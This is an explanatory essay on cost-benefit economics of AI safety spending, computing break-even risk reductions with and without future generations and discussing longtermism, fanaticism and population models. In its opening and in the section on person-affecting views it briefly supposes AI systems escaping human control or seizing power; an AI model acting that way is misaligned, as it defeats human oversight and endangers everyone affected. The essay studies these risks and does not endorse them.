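# Break-even probabilities for reducing AI risk, with and without counting future generations

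## What is a break-even probability, and whose lives can it count?

A break-even probability is the smallest reduction in the chance of a catastrophe at which a measure against that catastrophe is worth its cost. Regulators use it for dangers whose likelihood nobody can measure well, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a danger. Some researchers think AI systems more capable than people could escape human control or help malicious users build weapons, and that either could lead to billions of deaths or human extinction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. No such catastrophe has happened, so these estimates can't be checked against past frequencies.

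Break-even analysis works around this gap by running an ordinary cost-benefit analysis backwards. The analyst starts from the cost of a measure, calculates how much the measure would have to achieve to justify that cost, and then asks whether it is reasonable to expect that much. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), a post on an environmental law blog, gives an example adapted from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A project brings $60 million of benefits at a cost of $55 million, but it will also kill a thousand sea otters. Anyone who opposes the project because of the otters must value them at $5,000 each or more. The calculation doesn't determine what an otter is worth, but it narrows the question to whether an otter is worth at least $5,000.

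The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also relied on break-even analysis in much of its work on major counter-terrorism rules, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). Analysts usually calculate how likely an attack must be, or how much a rule must reduce that likelihood, for the rule's benefits to cover its costs. AI risk has the same structure, but the potential loss is much larger.

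The size of the loss depends on whose lives the analyst counts. A present-lives calculation includes only benefits to people alive now, while an all-generations calculation also includes benefits to every possible future person and gives them equal weight. For the same safety programme, the two can produce break-even probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude.

### The formula and a $10 billion example

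Suppose a measure costs C, and the catastrophe would destroy something worth V. If the measure lowers the probability of catastrophe by some amount, its expected benefit is that amount multiplied by V. The measure breaks even when the expected benefit equals C, so:

break-even reduction = C ÷ V

Suppose a US government programme of AI safety work costs $10 billion. This sum is realistic, since Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* allows up to $10 billion over a decade for AI safety and governance, within a wider package of measures against catastrophe. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, and that the government values each life at $10 million. The loss would be $3.4 quadrillion, and $10 billion divided by that is 0.0000029, or about 3 in a million. If the programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by more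 than that, its benefits exceed its cost, even if only Americans alive today are counted.

Few people have any feel for a reduction of 3 in a million. It helps to ask how large the danger must be in the first place, and for that the analyst needs one more assumption, the fraction of the danger that the programme removes. Call the fraction f. The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe over a stated period if nobody takes the measure. The reduction is f multiplied by the baseline risk, which gives:

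break-even baseline risk = C ÷ (f × V)

If the programme removes 1% of the risk, the baseline risk must be at least about 3 in 10,000 for the programme to break even. This threshold is inversely proportional to f, the fraction of the risk removed.

| Share of the risk that the programme removes | Baseline risk at which $10 billion breaks even |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 3 in 100,000 |
| 1% | about 3 in 10,000 |
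| 0.1% | about 3 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | about 3 in 100 |

For someone who thinks the baseline risk is 10%, the programme breaks even if it removes only about 0.003% of that risk. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million should reject the programme even if it would eliminate the risk entirely, because the whole risk is smaller than the break-even reduction.

Baseline risk also depends on the period, since 3 in 10,000 over ten years is roughly 3 in 100,000 per year. An analyst who compares a programme's effect over a decade with a risk estimate for the century will overstate what the programme can do. The term "baseline" is also somewhat ambiguous. The DHS *Risk Lexicon* (2010) defines baseline risk as the current level of risk with existing precautions in place, while Jones's model starts from the risk with no mitigation spending. For AI the two starting points may be far apart, because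 developers and governments already do some safety work, and a new programme can only remove the risk that remains.

### Absolute and relative reductions

The phrase "reduces the risk by 1%" causes much of the confusion in this area because it can mean an absolute reduction of one percentage point or a relative reduction of one hundredth of the original risk. A fall from 10% to 9%, for example, is an absolute reduction of one percentage point but a relative reduction of 10%.

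A 1% reduction in risk can mean 1% of the existing risk or one percentage point, and two estimates on the same web page show how much the difference can matter. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the century and a project that removes 1% of that risk, lowering it from 1% to 0.99%. In absolute terms, that is a reduction of one basis point (one hundredth of a percentage point, or 1 in 10,000). In the comments, a reader describes an earlier model in which 10,000 researchers working for ten years lower the risk from 7% to 6%, a reduction of one percentage point, which is a hundred times larger than Lewis's.

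The break-even reduction, C ÷ V, is always an absolute reduction in risk, whereas the fraction f is always relative. The $10 billion programme breaks even at a reduction of about 3 in a million, or 0.03 basis points.

### What goes into the value of the loss

The figure of $10 million per American is a value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists derive from what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. Shulman and Thornley describe the two usual methods, which are to ask a representative sample of people what they would pay, or to observe what people do pay, for example in the prices of smoke alarms and bike helmets or in the extra wages for dangerous jobs. The cut is often around 1 in 10,000 for the year. If 10,000 people will each pay $1,000 for that cut, they will pay $10 million in total for one fewer expected death among them.

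The name can suggest a price on a particular person's life, a misreading that a memorandum on the U.S. Coast Guard's website warns federal economists against. A VSL of $13.2 million means that people will pay something like $132 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The $3.4 quadrillion in the example is likewise not a sum anyone could pay, since it is more than a hundred times what the United States produces in a year. The programme would cut each American's risk of death by about 3 in a million, at a cost of about $29 per person. Economists estimate the VSL from small trades like this one, so in this respect the arithmetic is more reliable than the total suggests.

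It is less reliable when the risk is large. Jones multiplies $10 million by a 1% risk of death and finds that avoiding the risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. He reasonably explains that the payment protects all of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more, while output is an annual figure. But people who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of 1 in 10,000 may not be able to pay a hundred times as much to avoid a 1% risk.

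Ten million dollars is also a cautious round number. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) uses a VSL of $14.2 million for 2025 in its own analyses, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) and later updates. With the 2025 figure, the $10 billion programme breaks even at about 2 in a million.

A VSL is the same for a death at 85 as for a death at 5. Analysts who think the difference matters instead count life-years, each of which is one year of life for one person, or quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which also weight each year by health or wellbeing. For a rough world estimate, Lewis subtracts a mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5 to get an average loss of 32.5 years, then multiplies by the 7.6 billion people then alive to reach 247 billion life-years. Shulman and Thornley, working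 from American population projections, put the life-years at stake in the United States at about 14.6 billion. They mention $100,000 per QALY as roughly the level of a common American threshold for medical spending after updating for inflation and income growth. On those numbers, the $10 billion programme breaks even at about 7 in a million. Switching from lives to life-years therefore more than doubles the break-even probability here, mostly because the medical threshold puts a lower value on a year than the VSL implies.

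Discounting raises the break-even probability further. Cost-benefit analysts reduce the value of a future benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere and because people prefer to receive benefits sooner. If the government pays the $10 billion today and the reduction in risk arrives only at the end of the decade, a 3% discount rate raises the break-even probability from about 3 in a million to about 4 in a million, and a 7% rate raises it to nearly 6 in a million.

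Shulman and Thornley report that the White House office that reviews regulations told agencies to use both of those rates. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lowered the rate to 2% in its 2023 revision of the guidance, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. OMB rescinded that revision in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The choice of rate changes the result by a factor of less than two over ten years, but it can determine the entire result over centuries.

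### Which catastrophe

The example assumes that everybody dies. Writers on the subject use several terms for what might go wrong, and these terms do not all refer to the same events.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Extinction is the death of everyone. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, they define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation, even one with many survivors. It excludes any disaster from which humanity recovers, however many people die and however long the recovery takes. The risks in these categories can differ greatly. For example, Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years at about 5%, but the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000.

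In a present-lives calculation, the death toll matters most. If the catastrophe kills 5 billion out of 9 billion people and Americans die in proportion, the value at stake is five ninths of what it would be if everyone died. The $10 billion programme must then reduce the risk by about 5 in a million, instead of 3, to break even. In an all-generations calculation, the main question is whether humanity recovers, because the loss of future generations can outweigh the deaths of everyone now alive.

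The distinction is awkward to apply to AI because people might permanently lose control over their future and still survive. Shulman and Thornley add Ord's 10% figure for existential risk from AI to their estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe. That step is sound only if an existential catastrophe from AI would also kill at least 5 billion people. It may well, but the definition of existential catastrophe does not guarantee it. Anyone who uses a published estimate of AI risk in a present-lives formula should therefore first check which event the estimate describes.

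### Whose lives

The example counts only a country's own citizens, as governments usually do when setting budgets. An analyst could instead value all of the world's roughly 8 billion people at the same $10 million each, and the break-even reduction would fall to about 1 in 8 million.

The larger disagreement is about people who do not exist yet. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, no matter whose it is. In Lewis's illustration, creating a person who lives happily for 50 years is just as good as giving 50 more happy years to someone who already exists. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it would prevent a vast number of happy lives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome's value depends on how it affects particular people, and creating a happy person adds little or nothing. Extinction is still terrible on this view because it kills everyone alive,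 but the absence of future generations adds little to the loss.

Person-affecting views give different break-even probabilities depending on whom they count. One version counts only people who exist now, while another counts everyone who will exist whatever we decide. Lewis illustrates the difference with a bomb on a thousand-year timer. None of its victims is alive today, so under the first version, planting it is not wrong. The second version counts all the victims, but not the descendants they would have had. The first version also makes safety spending less attractive the further away the danger is, because more of the people alive today will have died of other causes before it arrives, and people born later do not count.

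The two versions give similar break-even probabilities when the catastrophe would happen within a decade. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025. The versions differ greatly if the catastrophe is a century away, because almost none of the life-years saved would go to people alive now.

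A reader commenting on Lewis's essay raised a difficulty for the broader version. Small changes in events alter who meets whom and when they conceive children, so any large policy changes the identity of nearly everyone born afterwards. Strictly speaking, then, almost no future person will exist "anyway". Defenders of the view have to count something looser, such as the number of people who will exist at a given time, which makes it less clear that the view is still about effects on particular people. A present-lives calculation avoids the problem by leaving out all future people, but it then gives no reason to object to the bomb.

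### Reading the figure as a price

A break-even probability is the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a programme's cost. On the simplest assumptions, a $10 billion programme would have to reduce the risk by at least 3 in a million. Estimates of the value of life can't show whether the programme would achieve that reduction. DHS gives the example of a security policy that would have had to lower the probability of an attack by a factor of 100 to cover its costs. Officials judged that unlikely and rejected the policy. They might have approved it if they had considered only how terrible an attack would be.

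The judgement is harder for AI safety because the required reduction is far too small to observe. Shulman and Thornley suggest imagining a huge number of worlds that resemble ours in everything we know and vary in everything we are unsure about. The $10 billion programme breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened in 3 out of every million of these worlds. A badly designed programme could still miss this seemingly low threshold, and one that sped up dangerous research could raise the risk. Even if the $10 billion as a whole is worth spending, the last billion may not be, because in Jones's model each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before.

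People's answers also change with the wording. Legal Planet notes that someone who hesitates to spend $5 million on a thousand otters may readily agree that each of ten million people should give fifty cents. Similarly, $10 billion for 3 chances in a million may sound extravagant, while $29 per person for protection against human extinction may sound cheap, though both describe the same programme.

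A break-even probability is also different from a technology's maximum acceptable risk, the highest chance of catastrophe at which developing it still benefits the people whose lives are counted. Jones has studied both. In a 2024 paper, he asked what risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. In the 2025 paper, he takes it as given that developers will build AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The two calculations overlap when a safety measure works by delaying AI, because the benefits people lose by waiting then count against the measure. Otherwise the answers are compatible. A person could accept a 5% risk to get the technology and still think it worth spending $10 billion to lower that risk to 4.99%.

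## How small a risk reduction is worth buying if every future person counts?

If every possible future person counts as much as a person alive now, the $10 billion programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 1 in 10 trillion. If only living Americans count, it must reduce the risk by about 3 in a million, some 30 million times more. The two calculations differ only in V, the value of what a catastrophe would destroy.

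Four premises support such a large V: the future may hold vastly more people than are alive today, their lives will be good on balance, a world with more good lives is better than one with fewer, and people alive now can change the probability that those lives happen. Anyone who accepts all four, and who values a gamble by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability, must conclude that extinction would be far worse than the 8 billion deaths it involves, and that even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth a great deal.

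The philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on this argument in 2013, and *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes and reconstructs the passage. Suppose humanity stays on Earth, with a population of one billion, for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. A measure that lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth as much as saving 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million, lives.

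The multiplication assumes that if humanity avoids this catastrophe, it will survive for the full billion years. Thorstad models how the total changes when later risks can still cut the future short, as does Muñoz Morán in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*.

### The size of the future

Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, describe 10¹⁶ as a typical lower-end estimate. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, multiply how long civilisation might last by how many lives each century could support, and some of their scenarios give much higher totals. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species, with 10 billion lives per century, the total is 10¹⁴ lives. If it settles the Solar System, the total is 10²⁷. If conscious digital beings fill the Milky Way, it is 10⁴⁵.

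An average over numbers so far apart depends almost entirely on the largest. A 1 in 10,000 chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would by itself add 10³² expected lives. By contrast, even a 50% chance that nobody lives after us would only halve the total. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. Because some readers may not want policy to depend on slim chances of galactic settlement, they also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴. The low estimate comes from giving the Solar System scenario a one in a billion chance and ruling out everything larger. The restricted one leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

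### What present action can change

A large future matters to a decision now only if the decision affects it, and the effects of most actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill argue that extinction is an exception because it is a "persistent state", a condition that lasts extremely long once the world enters it. If humanity goes extinct, it will not evolve again. An action that changes the probability of extinction this century therefore changes the expected number of people in every later century.

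Greaves and MacAskill's best-documented example is the Spaceguard Survey, which began tracking near-Earth asteroids in the 1990s and had cost $71 million by 2012. An asteroid at least 10 km wide hits Earth in about 1 of every 1.5 million centuries. They assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning reduces that risk by 5%. Under these assumptions, every $100 spent on the survey lowered the probability of extinction by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

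Thorstad reports their result as fourteen cents per life saved. The figures in their 2021 working paper imply about 20 cents if the future holds 10¹⁸ people. With 10¹⁴ people, the same survey saves a life for about $2,000. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, uses a later cost estimate of $600 million and gets $18,000 per life for the Earthbound future. If asteroids never cause extinction and only kill people in the years around an impact, he gets $31,600. So unless there will be more people than the Earthbound scenario allows, counting all future generations cuts the cost of saving a life through this survey by less than half.

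Greaves and MacAskill make similar estimates for other dangers. They compare each with insecticide-treated bed nets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100 by preventing malaria.

| Spending | Lives saved per $100 if the future holds 10²⁴ people | 10¹⁸ people | 10¹⁴ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past asteroid survey | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
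| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

With 10¹⁴ future people, AI work is the only option still open to funders that is more cost-effective than bed nets. It also has the least evidence behind it, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, a figure that is supported by surveys and below most expert estimates. They also assume, based only on their own judgement, that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of that risk. Together, these give an absolute reduction of at least 1 in 100,000.

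### The $10 billion programme with 10¹⁶ lives

At $10 million a life, a $10 billion programme breaks even if it saves 1,000 lives in expectation. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, that requires a risk reduction of only 1 in 10 trillion, compared with 3 in a million when only Americans are counted. Counting everyone now alive lowers the break-even figure by a factor of about 24, and counting future generations lowers it by a further factor of more than a million.

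The $10 million figure suits this calculation poorly, because it reflects what living people pay for their own safety, and nobody can observe what people born 10,000 years from now would pay. A philanthropist would more naturally ask what else the money could do. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves a life. $10 billion would therefore save 2 million people from malaria, if the cost per life stayed constant at that scale. To match that, the programme must lower the probability of extinction by 2 million divided by 10¹⁶, or 2 in 10 billion.

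| Expected future lives | Break-even reduction at $10 million a life | Break-even reduction at $5,000 a life |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 1 in 100 billion | 2 in 100 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10 trillion | 2 in 10 billion |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 2 in 1 trillion |
| 10²⁴ | 1 in 10²¹ | 2 in 10¹⁸ |

These thresholds give every life the same weight, no matter when it is lived. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument fails if wellbeing counts for even modestly less merely because it comes later, though they note that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting.

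One of their examples shows how easily the left-hand thresholds are met. To illustrate beliefs on which AI safety would be less cost-effective than bed nets, they assume that there will be 10¹⁴ future people, that the chance of AI catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, and that $1 billion would remove only 1/100,000 of that chance. They consider this combination unreasonably pessimistic, but it still implies one life saved per $100,000, a hundredth of the $10 million at which a government values a life. A government that applied its usual value of life to every future person would therefore approve the spending even on these assumptions.

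### Is it a loss if good lives never happen?

On a person-affecting view, V shrinks to roughly the value of the people alive now, because extinction can't make things worse for people who are never born. Raising the estimate of the future population doesn't address this objection, which is about how much each missing life counts. Shulman and Thornley think many people reject the claim that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss.

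Greaves and MacAskill's best reply applies to AI in particular. An AI system that seized power might go on to settle other star systems, and a dictator who used AI to entrench his rule might want a great many followers. The future population would then be large whatever happened, and safety work would affect how well those people lived. On most person-affecting views, that matters. The exceptions are narrow versions on which two futures containing different people can't be compared, and Greaves and MacAskill consider those versions implausible for this reason. The reply supports concern for the far future, but not the thresholds above, which are based on lives that never happen. Calculating thresholds from this reply would require an estimate of how much worse the lives would be.

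The objection raises the break-even reduction less for someone who is unsure about the total view than for someone who rejects it. Suppose a person thinks the total view has a 1% chance of being right, and averages the programme's value across moral views. Their break-even reduction rises only a hundredfold, to 1 in 100 billion. Many people will find that averaging suspect, because the result is determined by a theory they think is 99% likely to be false.

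### What if the future is bad?

Some philosophers doubt that human survival is good at all. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad describes the worry that humanity could spread so much death and suffering that the universe would be better off without it. V would then be negative, and the more a programme reduced the risk of extinction, the more harm it would do.

Moderate pessimism has little effect on the threshold. If the future will be either good or equally bad, with a 51% chance of being good, the expected value of survival is 2% of what it would be if a good future were certain. The break-even reduction then rises by a factor of 50, but only to 1 in 200 billion. At 50% no reduction is worth buying, and at 49% the programme is as harmful as it was beneficial at 51%. The result depends on whether the future's expected value is positive or negative, and thoughtful people could easily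 disagree about that.

Greaves and MacAskill again respond with the example of AI. If a long-lasting civilisation will exist either way, improving it is worthwhile even if it would otherwise be worse than no civilisation at all. This argument supports measures that improve how AI systems or their owners would govern, but not measures whose only effect is to prevent human extinction, such as asteroid detection.

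### Should tiny probabilities of vast value decide?

The thresholds also depend on multiplying probabilities by payoffs, however small the probability or large the payoff. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times more than the safe option, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the willingness to give up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough payoff.

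Greaves and MacAskill compare the problem to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment from a 2009 paper by Bostrom. An unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. The passer-by is nearly certain that the stranger is lying. But the stranger can keep increasing the promised benefit faster than the passer-by's confidence in the promise falls, so a strict maximiser of expected value eventually hands over the wallet.

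The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas defend fanaticism indirectly, by showing what its opponents must accept. As Greaves and MacAskill report the argument, it begins with a certain, fairly large benefit, followed by a series of gambles. Each has a very slightly lower chance of winning than the option before it and a far better prize, until the prize is enormous and the chance minute. Each step looks like an improvement, but anyone with consistent preferences who prefers the certain benefit to the final gamble must refuse at least one. At that step, no prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in the chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity and show that it leads to other implausible results, such as making the value of an option depend on events it can't affect.

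This is a serious argument, but it shows only that both positions are uncomfortable. Greaves and MacAskill accept that fanaticism is one of the most plausible ways their case could fail, and that research on alternatives is at an early stage.

They also reply that the probabilities in their own case aren't very small. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody considers it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. Their estimate for $1 billion of AI work is 1 in 100,000, ten times that risk. They are less confident about individuals, because a $10,000 donor's share of the same effect is only 1 in 10 billion.

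The comparison with helmets works for a government that expects a reduction of 1 in 100,000, but at that level the $10 billion programme already pays for itself on present American lives alone. Counting future people changes the decision when the expected reduction is between 1 in 10 trillion and 3 in a million. Most of that range is below the risk of a 35-mile bicycle ride, and the bottom of it is ten million times smaller than that risk. The comparison therefore does little to support most of the spending that only future lives could justify.

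### Why the threshold separates almost nothing

Even for someone who accepts every premise and isn't troubled by fanaticism, the threshold of 1 in 10 trillion gives very little guidance, because nearly any large programme might change the probability of extinction by that much. If the baseline risk is 10%, the threshold is a trillionth of the risk. A $10 billion road-building programme might make a country slightly richer and more stable, and so slightly better at handling a crisis. It might also speed up the construction of data centres and bring dangerous AI systems a little sooner. No study could show that either effect is smaller than a trillionth of the risk.

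An AI safety programme that might backfire has the same ambiguity. Suppose it will either lower or raise the risk by 1 in 100,000. To break even, it needs about a 65% chance of lowering the risk if only living Americans count, but 50.0000005% if 10¹⁶ future lives are included. With that many lives, the programme's cost has almost no effect on the result, and the programme passes if it is even slightly more likely to help than to harm.

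Greaves and MacAskill think that question often has an answer. For trivial choices, such as where to go shopping, the unforeseeable effects on the far future plausibly cancel out. Work on AI safety is different because people do it in order to make AI safer, and it would be too pessimistic to insist that they are as likely to make things worse as to succeed. That seems right for a well-run programme, but history gives some reason for caution. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. These people might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never thought of promoting science. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can only act on the best estimates available to them. That may be true, but the estimates may still be poor.

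Thorstad disputes that ordinary programmes matter so much for the far future. He cites research on historical persistence as evidence that most actions have no large lasting effects, and he argues that the probability of a long-run effect usually falls quickly as the effect gets larger. If it falls quickly enough, roads have almost no expected effect on extinction and can be left out of the comparison. That would leave fewer programmes to compare, but nobody can measure how fast such probabilities fall at one part in 10 trillion.

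The low threshold would also justify extravagant spending. With V at 10²³ dollars, reducing the risk by one in a million is worth $100 quadrillion, or roughly a thousand years of the world's current output. Shulman and Thornley object that the argument "overshoots" because it would have governments impose extreme costs on the living for tiny reductions in risk.

A donor with a fixed budget can avoid both problems by comparing projects with each other instead of with a price per life. If $1 billion spent on the best available project lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, and further billions work equally well, then $10 billion lowers it by 1 in 10,000. Any other $10 billion project must lower the risk by at least that much to be worth funding. That threshold is a billion times higher than 1 in 10 trillion, and it is also higher than the present-lives threshold.

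### Other ways to change how many people ever live

The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden make such a comparison in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025). They accept the total view and the premise of a vast future, but question the assumption that only extinction changes the long-run number of people. Advocates of extinction-risk work usually assume that after any lesser disaster the population eventually returns to the path it would have followed. Alexandrie and Eden examine three standard economic models of fertility and find that only one clearly supports this assumption.

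If a disaster kills half of humanity and social norms fix family size, each survivor will have as many children as they would have had without the disaster. The population will then always be half what it would have been, so preventing the disaster saves half of all future lives.

In the Malthusian model, natural resources cap the population. When some people die, the survivors have more land each, so their incomes rise and births increase until the population recovers. But anything that permanently expands resources also permanently raises the population, so expanding resources competes with reducing extinction risk as a way to increase the number of future people.

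The Barro-Becker model, a standard tool for studying modern fertility, has no fixed resource limit. A disaster that spares buildings and machines makes the survivors wealthier, which encourages them to have children. It also raises wages, so parents give up more income for the time they spend on children. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the long-run loss is proportionally smaller than the initial loss for disasters that kill less than about 13% of people, and larger for those that kill more. Alexandrie and Eden treat this only as evidence that the long-run loss could be proportionally larger than the initial one.

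Another of their results needs no calibration. If a nuclear war destroys half the people and half the capital, each survivor has as much capital to work with as before. Wages therefore don't change, and people have no economic reason to alter the size of their families, so the population is permanently halved.

Alexandrie and Eden design a package to show that money can buy a lasting increase in population as well as prevent a loss. Each $45,000 package combines $5,000 for bed nets, enough to save one life, with $40,000 of capital, about one person's share of the world's stock, so the extra person leaves the ratio of capital to workers unchanged. For $10 billion, these packages save about 222,000 people, or 28 for every million now alive. If that proportional increase lasts, the number of future lives also rises by 28 per million, however many there would otherwise be.

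An AI safety programme of the same cost must therefore lower the probability of extinction by about 3 in 100,000 to do equally well. The size of the future cancels out because both measures scale with it. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI work is three to four times the required reduction if returns stay constant. Their estimate for pandemic spending is less than a thousandth of the required reduction.

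Alexandrie and Eden don't recommend the package. They call it unconventional and perhaps politically impractical, and its value depends on the Barro-Becker model holding indefinitely. The model is also hard to reconcile with the largest population estimates, which assume that civilisation grows until it reaches the limits of its environment. A population that always fills its environment will eventually make up for lives lost today. The main alternative to reducing extinction risk would then be to enlarge the environment permanently, such as by settling space faster, although Bostrom argued in 2003 that reducing existential risk matters far more than settling it sooner.

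Alexandrie and Eden's general ranking of risks also assumes that governments already spread their spending so that the last dollar spent on each danger saves the same number of present lives. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend far too little on catastrophes even by that standard. If they are right, work against catastrophic risks could be better value than the ranking implies, because governments have not yet paid for some cheap ways to reduce those risks.

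## How large must the risk reduction be if only people now alive count?

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes, and their calculation depends little on future generations. They estimate that a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost at most $400 billion over ten years and would benefit Americans by at least $646 billion. About $517 billion of that benefit would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the benefits exceed the cost even if nobody born later counts.

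They don't give the smallest risk reduction that would make the measures worthwhile, but it can be calculated from their figures. The full set of measures breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 0.08 points if only living Americans count. The AI work within the set costs much less and breaks even at about 0.0015 points.

### From a 17% risk to $646 billion

The calculation starts with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, so the chance of at least one is 17%. If the risk is the same in each decade, that is about 1.85% per decade.

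A global catastrophe here means at least 5 billion deaths, and the world's population is projected to stay below 9 billion until 2035, so each person's chance of dying in one is at least five ninths. Five ninths of 1.85% is 1.03%. About 6% of today's Americans will die of other causes during the decade, which brings the average American's risk down to roughly 1%. That is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident over the same period.

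For AI, the doubtful step is spreading the risk evenly across decades. Ord's 10% combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Someone who accepts the 20% but expects human-level AI within a few years should put the risk for this decade well above the 1% or so that an even spread implies. Shulman and Thornley also consider the possibility that the critical years for AI are more than a decade away, but say the world will probably be better prepared by then.

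The 1% figure makes the assumed reduction believable, since no programme can remove 0.1 percentage points from a risk smaller than that. It doesn't enter the benefit calculation.

Most of the $400 billion is for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley take the $88.2 billion that the Biden administration requested over five years for pandemic preparedness and double it to cover ten. They add about $122 billion for a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, and a small sum for the Biological Weapons Convention. Nuclear measures and AI safety each get up to $10 billion. The total is $319.6 billion, of which AI safety accounts for about 3%, and they round it up to $400 billion.

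They expect all this to lower the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is about a twentieth of the risk. This estimate is based on judgement.

Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that comes to 181,500 expected deaths avoided. Shulman and Thornley value each at $7 million, roughly the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation used for 2021, and get $1.27 trillion. They then assume the government pays the full cost at the start of the decade and the risk falls only at the end. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years roughly halves the benefit, to $646 billion.

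The $517 billion is 80% of the $646 billion, since 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. This step is slightly inconsistent, because the $646 billion is based on deaths, not life-years. Children born after 2025 would have the most years left to live, but they would make up only about a tenth of the population in 2035. If each death counts equally, Americans already alive receive closer to 90% of the benefit, so $517 billion is somewhat low.

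Shulman and Thornley think most of these inputs are too cautious. Their preferred case uses a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, DOT's main figure of $11.8 million per life for 2021, and a discount rate of 3%. The benefit rises to about $8 trillion, slightly more than 20 times the cost, or about 16 times if only living Americans count.

The larger reduction accounts for a factor of five in that improvement, and the other two changes together account for a factor of about 2.5. The larger reduction is also a much stronger claim, because on their own estimate of the danger, cutting the risk by 0.5 percentage points would remove more than a quarter of the catastrophic risk from nuclear war, pandemics and AI this decade.

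### The thresholds they leave implicit

If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, preventing the whole loss is worth a thousand times as much, or $646 trillion. Dividing the $400 billion cost by that gives a break-even reduction of 0.062 points. With $517 trillion at stake for living Americans, the break-even reduction is 0.077 points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of 0.1 points, which they call a low bar. That clears both thresholds, but not by much. If the measures achieved only half that reduction, their benefits would fall short of their cost on these cautious values.

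The set could also pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI work within it would fail one. Shulman and Thornley give a separate argument for the pandemic measures that doesn't rely on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the annual risk is around 1%. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. AI safety has no comparable record, so its $10 billion has to pass the test on its own.

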